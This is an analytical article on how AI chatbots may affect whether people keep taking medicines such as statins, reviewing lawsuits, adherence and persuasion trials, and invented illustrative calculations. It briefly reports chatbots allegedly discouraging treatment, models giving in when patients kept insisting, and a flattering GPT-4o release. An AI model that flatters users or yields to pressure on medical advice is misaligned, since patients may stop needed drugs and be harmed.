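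Other lawsuits about ChatGPT's medical advice are less relevant to stopping a medicine. In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before he developed life-threatening blood clots in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a suit about taking drugs, and OpenAI again replied that the conversations involved an earlier version. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a third suit, about advice on treatment for a man's mental health.

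The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often harm occurs. The same two legal organizations are involved in the Winters and overdose cases, as Bloomberg Law's article and Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* show. Lawyers choose cases with serious injuries and a clear written record. Harm from stopping statins takes years to appear, so it would rarely lead to a lawsuit even if it were common.

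### Cases where a chatbot helped

Other accounts describe chatbots helping people take medicines safely or obtain them. OpenAI's *Beating the paperwork that stands between patients and care* (2026) describes Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disorder that can damage the kidneys. His doctor prescribed a drug to slow the damage, but his insurer refused to pay without evidence that it worked for his disease. After about four months of delay, Kaplan used ChatGPT to find the relevant studies and produce a five-page summary. He submitted it to arbitration and won approval.

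Kaplan also gives ChatGPT his list of medicines and checks with it before taking anything sold without a prescription. He once decided not to take a stomach remedy after ChatGPT warned him that it was risky because of his kidney disease. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, and there is no independent account of how dangerous the remedy would have been. An insurer's refusal can stop someone from starting a drug, and studies of nonadherence would count that patient as a non-starter even if he wanted it.

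Another of Shaffer's patients had nausea and constipation from Zepbound, a weight-loss drug, and asked AI for diet changes that might help. The suggestions included more water and fiber and fewer large, fatty or late meals. Shaffer agreed with them, and the patient then tolerated the drug better and got better results from it. The improvement might have come with time anyway, but the advice gave the patient something to try other than quitting.

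Successes like these are probably underreported. If someone reads a frightening story about statins, asks a chatbot about it and keeps taking her tablets, she has no reason to tell a lawyer or a journalist, and her pharmacy record will look the same as if she had never had any doubts.

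## Can chatbots help people stay on their medicines?

Chatbots that send reminders probably help some people take their medicines more regularly, though the gains look small in trials that used pharmacy records. Conversations with AI models have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and false health claims. But no published trial seems to have tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can persuade someone worried about a statin to keep taking it.

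Chatbots could plausibly help. The 62-year-old woman with stiff legs may see her doctor for only a few minutes a year, and may not like to admit that she is thinking of stopping. A chatbot is available on the evening she decides. It can answer as many questions as she has, in plain language, and draw on trial results that few doctors know by heart. So many people already ask chatbots about their health that even a low success rate could keep a lot of them on drugs they need.

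### What the adherence trials found

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence*, reviewed seven studies of people with long-term illnesses. They pooled the six randomized trials, which had 5,636 patients, and found a standardized mean difference of 0.69 in favor of chatbots (0.17 to 1.22).

Researchers calculate this number by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. This lets them combine trials that measured adherence on different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.69 means the average patient with a chatbot did better than about 75% of patients without one, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect.

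The six trials were very different from each other.

| Medicine and country | Patients | Length | Measure | Chatbot compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs, US | 4,640 | 12 months | Refill records | 63.0% of days covered, compared with 60.6% |
| Statins, US | 182 | 12 months | Refill records | 74.2% of days covered, compared with 63.9% |
| Blood-pressure drugs, Pakistan | 439 | 6 months | Questionnaire and pill counts | 83 of 220 adherent by pill count, compared with 2 of 219 |
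| Chemotherapy, India | 262 | 6 months | Questionnaire | 71.8% with moderate or high adherence, compared with 27.5% |
| Diabetes drugs, Spain | 85 | 6 months | Questionnaire | Rose from 58.6% to 72.4%, compared with a fall from 60% to 52% |
| Blood thinners after a stroke, US | 28 | 12 weeks | Pill counts | 97% adherence, compared with 91% |

The results varied far more than chance could explain, so the average of 0.69 doesn't describe a typical chatbot. It also gives little weight to the best evidence, a trial of heart drugs that had 82% of the patients and found almost no effect (0.05). When trials disagree this much, the standard method counts them nearly equally, whatever their size. A rough calculation that counts every patient equally gives about 0.2.

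The apparent effect depended heavily on how researchers measured adherence. The pooled effect was 1.14 in trials that used questionnaires and 1.05 in those that used pill counts, but only 0.13 in the two that used refill records (−0.10 to 0.37). Patients knew whether they had a chatbot, and after months of reminders they may not like to admit missing doses. Chen and colleagues rated all six trials as having a low risk of bias, which seems generous.

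The Pakistani result is hard to interpret because almost nobody in the comparison group counted as adherent, and because patients with the chatbot could also reach a doctor at any hour. But their blood pressure fell by about 7 mmHg more than the comparison group's, so the program as a whole probably helped them.

The statin trial is the most relevant. Its chatbot sent coaching messages at intervals of a week to a month, often around the time a refill was due. The gain of about 10 percentage points would mean 38 more days of tablets a year, but with only 182 patients, the true gain could be from less than 1 point to about 20. In the much larger trial of heart drugs, the chatbot messaged only patients who were at least a week late for a refill. The adjusted gain was 2.3 points (0.4 to 4.2), which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

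Chen and colleagues don't describe any of the seven chatbots as using a large language model. Most seemed to follow scripts or fixed rules and could not deal with unexpected questions without human help. These trials therefore provide little evidence about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

### Trials with a language model and with insulin

In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 patients at a Chinese hospital to OPBot, a chatbot that uses a language model, or to the usual teaching from nurses. They analyzed the 88 who finished. Patients in the chatbot group scored higher on a knowledge test when they left the hospital (a median of 80, compared with 75). Part of this gain may come from practice, since OPBot quizzed them on similar material. Nurses spent a median of 5 minutes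 teaching each patient in the chatbot group, compared with 23 minutes in the other group.

Over the next six months, the chatbot made no clear difference to total adherence (1.9 points out of 100, −8.2 to 11.9). Use of calcium supplements held up better over time in the chatbot group, but the chatbot had no reliable effect on diet, sunshine or exercise. The adherence score did not cover prescription drugs. The researchers had also set OPBot to answer any question about medicines or treatment with "Please consult your doctor," so it would have given no other advice to a patient who wanted to stop an osteoporosis drug because of side effects.

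The results for insulin are more encouraging. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues studied 32 Americans with type 2 diabetes who needed to start insulin or change their dose (*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, 2023). Every day, half of them told a smart speaker their blood sugar and last dose. The speaker then told them what dose to take next, using fixed rules their clinician had approved.

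After eight weeks, adherence was 82.9% with the speaker and 50.2% without it (a difference of 32.7 points, 8.0 to 57.4). These figures come from patients' own logs, and the comparison group had to fill in an online form, so some patients in that group may have taken insulin without recording it. But 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker reached their blood-sugar target, compared with 4 of the other 16, and poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar.

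The speaker used rules rather than a language model, and the patients had agreed to take insulin. It worked out the right dose between appointments, which is a very different task from persuading someone who has seen a video claiming that diet can replace insulin.

### Reminders help with forgetting more than doubt

All seven chatbots in Chen and colleagues' review sent reminders, which are useful for people who mean to take their tablets but forget. The woman with stiff legs hasn't forgotten hers, and a message every evening would remind her of a drug she thinks is hurting her.

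Even when people forget to take their medicines, it isn't clear that a chatbot helps more than something simpler. Zeng, Bonner and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, found the strongest evidence for ordinary text messages, which improved adherence and lowered blood pressure by about 6 mmHg in people with hypertension. In research they cite, adding conversational AI to home blood-pressure monitoring did not lower blood pressure further. They found no clinical trials showing that language models improve blood pressure, cholesterol or lasting habits in people with or at risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease.

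The evidence for older people, who take most of the statins, is especially inconsistent. In *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases*, Cheng, Huang and Tian (2026) found three trials with usable results on adherence. They did not calculate an average because the effects ranged from −0.28, which is worse than usual care, to 1.89. The negative result came from the only one of the three tools that they classed as AI.

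Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. Across 54 trials of medical AI, they found that conversational and adaptive tools had the most consistent benefits, including for adherence. But they counted trials with good results regardless of how large the benefits were, so a gain of 2 points could count as much as a gain of 30.

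People also tend to lose interest. In *Long-term lifestyle monitoring adherence in patients after cardiac intervention*, 100 heart patients were supposed to use a chatbot for a year. Median compliance fell from 64% in the first three months to 54% in the last three, and 43 patients dropped out. Statin users would need support for much longer than a year.

Human advisers have had mixed success with statins too. *Randomized Trial of a Pharmacist-Delivered Intervention for Improving Lipid-Lowering Medication Adherence* (Ma, Ockene and colleagues, 2010) found that five phone calls from a pharmacist made no difference among 689 heart patients (adherence was 0.88 with the calls and 0.90 without). Adherence was already high, which left little room for improvement. *Improving the physician-patient cardiovascular risk dialogue to improve statin adherence* (Casebeer, Huber and colleagues, 2009) found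 that brief counseling from a doctor, followed by mailings, led to 12.4 more days of filled prescriptions among new statin users. One of the second study's researchers worked for AstraZeneca, which sells a statin.

ADHERE-ASCVD, a large American trial published in August 2026, found that digital outreach improved short-term statin refills among people who had been taking the drugs irregularly, according to Drug Topics. In an editorial quoted by Epocrates, the cardiologist Luke Laffin is skeptical that calls or messages can produce lasting gains among the many high-risk patients who still don't take their medicines as prescribed. Some of those patients presumably have doubts that a reminder doesn't address.

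### Can a conversation change someone's mind?

Much of the hope that chatbots can persuade people goes back to a 2024 study in *Science*. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with a version of GPT-4 that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the researchers reported that the change lasted at least two months.

The same team, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), has since tried to find out why this works. In *Just the Facts*, they ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults, using GPT-4 in the first and GPT-5.2 in the second. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

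| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation, first experiment | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation, second experiment | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
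| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Of the changes tested, only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. A single message had an estimated 79% of the full effect (58% to 101%), so most of the benefit did not depend on back-and-forth discussion. This is encouraging because a worried statin user may ask one question and read one answer. It also suggests that a doctor or a well-written leaflet could do as well with the same evidence. However, the first experiment could have missed moderate differences between versions.

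Most people still believed their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation. Costello and colleagues measured belief only right after the conversation and did not measure behavior.

A belief about one's own body may also be harder to change than a conspiracy theory about the moon landing, because the woman can feel her own legs. Her suspicion also might be right, unlike most conspiracy theories.

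Health beliefs seem to respond similarly. In a seminar abstract, Zhang (2025) reported that talking with a language model reduced people's agreement with their own health misconceptions by 47% and their confidence in them by 37%. The comparison group also talked to a model, but about AI ethics in education, so chatting with AI does not by itself explain the change.

Vaccination trials show more clearly whether a change of mind leads to action. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Their children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, or the parents were unsure. Some parents chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. Others read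 official health leaflets or received nothing.

Both chatbots in the trial immediately made parents more willing to vaccinate, with standardized effects of 0.48 for the normal style and 0.33 for a chattier one. The leaflets did at least as well (0.53). After 45 days, only the leaflets still had an effect on willingness, and neither the leaflets nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. More parents gave up partway through in the chatbot groups. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the study's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026).

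A Chinese trial found almost the opposite. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents two weeks with a GPT-4 chatbot that drew its answers from an expert-checked database. Among 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of 1,377 parents who received usual care. However, willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not change relative to the usual-care group.

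Perhaps the chatbot mainly helped parents who were already willing, by answering practical questions about cost, age and where to go. The researchers also sent the link every four days, which would have reminded parents about the vaccine. Most of the difference came from appointments, which parents reported themselves. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received a dose.

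Some chatbots have had much larger effects on vaccination. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports that about 68% of South Asians in Hong Kong who used a chatbot had a flu vaccine within three months, compared with 2% of those who didn't use it. The paper cites another Hong Kong trial, in people aged 65 or older, that found a far smaller gap (50.5% compared with 35.5%). But even large effects may not carry over to statins, because someone can act on brief enthusiasm by booking a vaccine appointment, while a statin user has to keep taking tablets for years.

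### What would a good answer about aching legs do?

Suppose the woman types, "My statin makes my legs ache." A good answer would first check for signs of serious muscle damage, such as severe weakness or dark urine, because reassurance could harm someone who has it. Chatbots can't be relied on to ask for missing details, as the test of insulin advice for children showed.

If there are no danger signs, the answer should compare muscle pain on a statin with muscle pain on a placebo. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that relevant facts are the most persuasive part of an answer, and that the answer can be short. But it must not rule out the drug as the cause of her pain, because statins do cause muscle pain in some people.

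The next step is to explain the nocebo effect. The best evidence that this can reduce symptoms comes from cancer patients. The protocol *Preventing adverse events of chemotherapy by educating patients about the nocebo effect* planned to give half of 100 patients a session about the effect before treatment and the others a conversation of the same length, so that extra attention alone could not explain a difference. The results, in *Preventing adverse events of chemotherapy for gastrointestinal cancer by educating patients*, showed that a single session reduced side effects, though the researchers called for others to repeat the trial.

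Those patients spoke to a person at a clinic before they started treatment. The woman already has symptoms, and she might take an explanation of the nocebo effect to mean that she is imagining them. The answer should say plainly that the pain is real and that its cause is uncertain. People who learn about the nocebo effect also say they would look for less information about side effects, which could do harm if it meant ignoring severe weakness or dark urine.

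A study listed on Syfrah, a clinical trials website, may later provide evidence on statins. Researchers are developing educational material about side effects for people newly prescribed a statin and plan to enroll 30 participants.

The answer could also suggest that she pause the statin and try it again under her doctor's supervision. The SAMSON trial gives some support for this, because half of its participants were back on statins after seeing their own results. But SAMSON used placebo tablets, which a chatbot can't provide. Without them, she may be too quick to blame the statin if she stops and feels better. A chatbot could warn her about this beforehand and help her record her symptoms each day, on and off the drug. Her doctor would need to decide whether a pause is safe, especially if she has ever had a heart attack, and could suggest a lower dose or a different statin instead.

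Finally, the answer should get her to contact the person who prescribed the drug. Chatbots usually recommend this, but many users don't follow up. The Chinese vaccine trial suggests that a chatbot can increase the number who do. In that trial, 49.1% of parents who had access to the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. An offer to draft a message to her doctor might work better than a standard line telling her to make an appointment.

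No trial seems to have tested all these steps together, and the evidence for each one comes from different people with different problems. An answer that includes every step might also be so long that she stops reading before she reaches the advice to call her doctor.

### Would a general chatbot do as well?

The chatbots in the adherence trials contacted patients, but ChatGPT normally responds only when someone writes to it, so a person who quietly stops taking her tablets may never get help from it. It also usually lacks her refill date, unless she has provided it or connected ChatGPT to her records.

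The purpose-built tools also had a fixed goal. Sehgal and colleagues instructed their chatbot to encourage vaccination, and the model in the conspiracy studies had instructions to argue against the belief. A general chatbot tries to help with whatever the user wants. If the woman asks for reasons to stop her statin, it may give them. In the tests of models under pressure, many gave in when a patient kept insisting.

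Many of the trials also had human support. Nurses checked OPBot's conversations every day, and five of the seven studies in Chen and colleagues' review described safeguards such as alerts to staff or access to a doctor. The participants had also volunteered for a program to help with their health, so someone who distrusts her doctor and turns to a chatbot for a second opinion would probably not have joined.

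General chatbots have some advantages too. They can respond to an unusual worry that a scripted program would not recognize, and current models are more capable than those in most of these trials. Costello and colleagues also found that a model instructed only to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one instructed to persuade them. If that holds for medicines, a general chatbot would need to give accurate facts about the user's worry and keep to them if she disagreed, but it would not need to push her to stay on a statin.

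## What would make the total effect larger or smaller than that of news and search?

The total effect of chatbots depends on how many patients ask them about a medicine and how much the answers change what those patients do. Surveys show roughly how many ask, but nobody seems to have measured how much the answers influence patients' decisions. That influence depends partly on whether patients would otherwise have asked a doctor, used a search engine or done neither.

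### A simple calculation

The change in stopping can be written as a formula:

change in stopping = share of patients who ask × (chance of stopping after asking the chatbot − chance of stopping with the source it replaced)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people who start a statin ask a chatbot about it in the first six months, and asking raises their chance of stopping by 2 percentage points. The share of all new users who stop would then rise by 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 points. If asking lowered the chance by 2 points instead, the share would fall by 0.4 points.

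A small change in the stopping rate among patients who ask chatbots would give chatbots more effect than ordinary news coverage, but matching a national controversy would take a much larger change. If critical news caused 1.3% of early discontinuation in Denmark, where 13.6% of new users stopped early, it added about 0.18 percentage points to the rate. If 20% of patients asked chatbots, a change of 0.9 points in their stopping rate would match that. Matching the British controversy, when about 2% of statin users stopped, would take a change of 10 points.

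### What does the chatbot replace?

The same chatbot answers can increase or reduce the number of people who stop their medicine, depending on what people would have used instead. The numbers in this table are also invented. In this example, everyone who asks the chatbot has a 10% chance of stopping afterwards.

| What the patient would otherwise have used | Share of people who ask | Chance of stopping without the chatbot | Contribution to the difference (points) |
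|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10% | 5% | +0.5 |
| Search engine | 50% | 12% | −1.0 |
| Forum or social media | 10% | 20% | −1.0 |
| Nothing | 30% | 8% | +0.6 |

The contributions add up to −0.9 points among people who ask. If 20% of patients ask, stopping falls by 0.18 points overall. But if 30% of the people who ask would otherwise have gone to a doctor and only 30% to a search engine, the difference becomes +0.5 points and stopping rises by 0.1 points overall, even though the chatbot gives the same answers.

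Search engines are probably what chatbots replace most often. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) reports a recurring theme from British patient-safety workshops that October: patients now use AI where they once used Google, and some use it to critique their medication plan. Karandeep Singh, a doctor quoted in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), sees AI tools as an upgraded version of the health searches people have done for decades.

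However, most people who use chatbots have not given up searching. *Laypeople's use of and attitudes toward large language models and search engines* reports a survey of 2,002 Americans, of whom 1,913 had used search engines for health questions and 642 had used language models. At least 86% of the language-model users must therefore have used a search engine too. A worried patient may read web pages as well as a chatbot's answer.

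Switching from search to a chatbot may not lead to better decisions. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) compared four search engines with seven language models on 150 questions. The search engines answered 50% to 70% correctly, and the language models about 80%. But in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot did no better than those using their usual sources, mostly search engines.

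A trial listed on Syfrah will compare DeepSeek with a search engine more directly. It will cover diagnosing common illnesses and deciding when to seek care, but not decisions about medicines.

Chatbots seem to supplement doctors more often than they replace them. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of more than 5,500 American adults by the polling company Gallup in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% after a visit. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with 32% who had asked AI.

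Some people do use AI instead of seeing a doctor, though. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, but only a quarter of adults had used AI for health information, and 14% of that group would be closer to 9 million. Many of those visits may have been unnecessary. Swenson and Sanders describe a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections who asks ChatGPT, not her doctor, about any symptoms, which is a more worrying habit for someone on a long-term medicine.

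Other people would probably have asked nobody without a chatbot. Swenson and Sanders report that about four in ten recent users in the Gallup survey wanted help outside normal hours, and about two in ten were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Without a chatbot, someone worried about her statin at 11 at night might have gone to bed and forgotten about it. She might also have stopped taking it without telling anyone, in which case even a mediocre answer could help.

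For people who would otherwise have used social media, the best clue is whether they check with a doctor afterwards. KFF found that only 36% of people who get health information from social media usually do. In its separate poll on AI, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up. This suggests that chatbot users follow up more often, but the figures are hard to compare because the first question was about a usual habit and the second was about whether people had followed up at all.

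These surveys mostly ask people why they used AI, not what they would have done without it. A better survey would ask people what their most recent question about a medicine was and where they would have gone for an answer if no chatbot had been available, though they may not know.

### Do chatbots reach people who have no doubts?

A television program can raise doubts in someone who has taken her tablets for years without thinking about them, whereas people who go to a chatbot usually already have a question. In the Gallup survey, 58% of recent users had asked about physical symptoms and 46% about the side effects of medicines.

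This means chatbots could reduce stopping more than news can. Suppose a contented patient has a 3% chance of stopping. A frightening story could raise that a lot, but even perfect information can't lower it by more than 3 percentage points. If a patient who already blames her statin has a 40% chance of stopping, a good answer could lower it by 10 or 20 points. A bad answer could also do more damage, because she may need only a little encouragement to stop.

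AI summaries in search results reach more people than chatbots do. KFF points out that much of the public may be getting health information from AI without looking for it, since 68% of adults had used a search engine for health advice in the past year. Someone who only wants to know whether she can eat grapefruit with simvastatin may read a summary about muscle damage. But the summaries probably affect each person less than chatbots do, since a reader might have seen the same warning in the first search result anyway.

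### What happens on the day of a news scare?

Chatbots that can search the web can pass on a news story within hours of publication, and they can also correct it. In November 2026, for example, a trial of stopping statins in people aged 70 or over made the news. *Common heart pill under scrutiny for older patients* (Rudy, 2026) reported that some older adults might be able to stop with little added risk over two years, but that the trial raised concerns about longer-term safety.

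The 62-year-old woman with stiff legs might see that headline and ask a chatbot whether she can stop. A good answer would tell her that the trial included nobody her age. But the chatbot could easily make the mistake of shortening the news to "stopping statins is generally safe," because the American Heart Association titled its own announcement "Discontinuing statins generally safe for older adults without heart disease."

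Even if a chatbot corrects a story for many people, it may not reduce the total number who stop their medicine. In an invented example, 10,000 statin users see a frightening story, and 200 of them would stop because of it. 1,000 of the users ask a chatbot, including 80 of those 200. If the answers persuade half of the 80 to continue, 40 fewer people stop. But if the answers also lead 5% of the other 920 to stop, 46 more people do. Most people who ask about a story were never going to act on it, so a small harmful effect on them can cancel out a large benefit to the people most at risk of stopping.

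### The same total with different drugs and patients

Even if chatbots left the total unchanged, they could still affect who stops, when they stop and which drugs they stop. After the Australian program *Catalyst*, the weekly number of people stopping statins peaked at almost 29% above normal, and an estimated 28,784 extra people stopped in about 18 weeks. A rough calculation suggests that if the same number had stopped evenly over a year, the weekly figure would have been only about 5% above normal, or about 1% if they had stopped over four years.

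Doctors might not notice an increase that small. After a broadcast, they know what their patients have seen and can prepare an answer, and a regulator can issue a statement. If a thousand people each stop a medicine after a private conversation with a chatbot, doctors and regulators have no single claim to answer.

News also focuses on a few well-known drugs, while people can ask a chatbot about any medicine they take. Chatbots could therefore lead people to stop taking drugs that never had alarming news coverage, including some that are dangerous to stop suddenly.

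AI may also affect different patients. Many statin users are older, but younger and poorer people are more likely to use AI because they can't easily see a doctor. KFF found that 38% of people under 30 who had used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 or over. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. If these people stop a medicine, they may not have a doctor who would notice.

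### Why a slow rise would be hard to detect

An interrupted time series needs a known date, but chatbots have spread gradually. Suppose the share of new statin users who ask a chatbot climbs steadily from zero to 20% over four years, and asking raises their chance of stopping by 2 percentage points. Early discontinuation would rise by 0.1 points a year. In Denmark, it rose by an average of 0.8 points a year between 1995 and 2010 without chatbots. The effect of chatbots would only slightly steepen a trend that already had several possible causes.

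The usual negative controls would not help much either. The British study used glaucoma drugs as its comparison, but people ask chatbots about those too. If chatbots made people stop glaucoma drugs as well as the drug being studied, the comparison would hide the effect.

Some changes to chatbots happen on known dates, such as the release of a new version or the launch of a health service. But pharmacy records can show a person stopping a medicine long after she did. Someone who stops today may have two months of tablets left, and will appear to stop only when she misses her next refill. The flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 was fully available for only about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, so any effect on refills would be very hard to detect.

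Researchers could ask volunteers to share their chat histories and pharmacy records, to see what each person asked, what the chatbot replied and whether the person collected the next prescription. Some people might agree, since in KFF's poll 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded medical information such as test results. But 77% of all adults were concerned about the privacy of such information, so the volunteers might be unusual.

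Linked records would still not show whether the doubts came before the conversation. Researchers could address this by comparing people who asked nearly the same question but happened to get different replies. Bean and colleagues found that a chatbot's advice could change dramatically with the words people used, so there may be many such pairs. Randomly assigning replies would be better still. For example, half of the people who ask about muscle pain could be told its rate on a placebo as well as on a statin.

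A trial like that would need only about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12% stopping. Detecting a rise from 13.6% to 14.0% in the whole population would take about 117,000 people in each of two comparable groups. National registries are large enough, but stopping rates in groups of patients from different years usually differ by more than 0.4 percentage points for other reasons.

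### How much harm does each decision to stop cause?

The total effect depends on how many people stop and on whether stopping is dangerous, harmless or a good idea for them. *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (Lin, 2026) reports that the major statin trials generally did not enroll people over 75. Doctors have therefore had little evidence to use when an older patient asks whether to continue.

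STREAM, the trial in the November headlines, tested this directly. Rodondi, Haller and colleagues published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Campbell (2026) gives the main results in *STREAM*. The researchers randomly assigned 1,880 people in Switzerland, the Netherlands and France to stop or continue their statins. Everyone was at least 70, had no known cardiovascular disease, had at least two chronic conditions and had taken a statin for at least a year. Their average age was 77.5. Under the protocol, *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’*, people in the stopping group took no statin from the next scheduled dose and also stopped any other cholesterol drugs.

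The main measure was time alive without a heart attack or an ischemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) in the first two years. It averaged 96.5 weeks for those who stopped and 98.5 weeks for those who continued, a difference of 2.0 weeks (0.3 to 3.7). The researchers had decided in advance to call stopping "noninferior," meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out a loss of more than 5.2 weeks.

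That limit was generous. An average loss of 5.2 weeks would result if one extra person in ten had a heart attack, had a stroke or died halfway through the two years. Stopping could therefore pass the test and still cause harm, and it seems to have done so. Over the whole follow-up, 12.7% of those who stopped had one of these events, compared with 9.2% of those who continued (hazard ratio 1.38, 1.05 to 1.81).

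The researchers estimated one extra event over two years for every 40 people who stopped. The raw percentages work out to one in 29, presumably because they include events after the second year. After the trial ended, its safety board recommended advising people who had stopped to discuss restarting with their doctors.

Stopping also made little difference to quality of life, pain, falls or the risk of muscle loss. There was no placebo, so people knew they had stopped, and any who blamed the drug for their aches had reason to report feeling better. But everyone had taken a statin for at least a year, so people who reacted badly to statins had probably quit before the study began.

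A smaller French trial was more favorable to stopping. Researchers assigned 1,160 people aged 75 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease to stop or continue statins. After three years, 7.2% of those who stopped had died, compared with 7.9% of those who continued, according to Epocrates. These people were healthier than STREAM's participants, whose death rate over three years was about twice as high. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to discontinuation of statins for primary prevention*, Bryan Williams of the British Heart Foundation called the trial "only of modest size" and stressed that it did not cover people with heart disease.

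Rita Redberg, one of STREAM's researchers, thinks stopping is safe for most people of this age who have never had a cardiovascular event, but says the result does not support a general recommendation to stop. Anderson explains in *Top Take-Home Messages for Geriatric Clinicians* that American guidelines also advise against deciding on age alone.

The case for stopping statins is strongest near the end of life. For people over 65 with less than a year to live, stopping probably does not raise the risk of death or a serious heart event, according to the *Statin deprescribing information pamphlet* (2025). *Target trial emulation of statin discontinuation in multimorbid older adults with polypharmacy* cites a small trial in palliative care in which people who stopped had a better quality of life than those who continued, and did not have more cardiovascular events. A chatbot that persuaded such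 a patient to continue would raise adherence figures without helping the patient.

For people who have had a heart attack, by contrast, the benefit of statins is well established, and neither STREAM nor the French trial included them. In a cohort study of older long-term users, stopping was associated with one extra major cardiovascular event a year for every 77 people with cardiovascular disease and one for every 112 people without it. The study did not assign people to stop, so other differences between those who stopped and those who continued may explain part of this association.

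Heart attack survivors were the least likely to react to the Danish tabloid article of 2008. That pattern might not hold with chatbots if people forget to mention an old heart attack and get an answer meant for someone at low risk.

In the invented example at the start, chatbots made an extra 40 in every 10,000 patients (0.4%) stop. If those 40 were all like STREAM's participants, about one extra person would have a heart attack or stroke or die within two years. Stopping insulin can kill someone with type 1 diabetes within days. So if chatbots kept 40 people on their statins but led one person to stop insulin, the total harm could be greater even though fewer people stopped a medicine.
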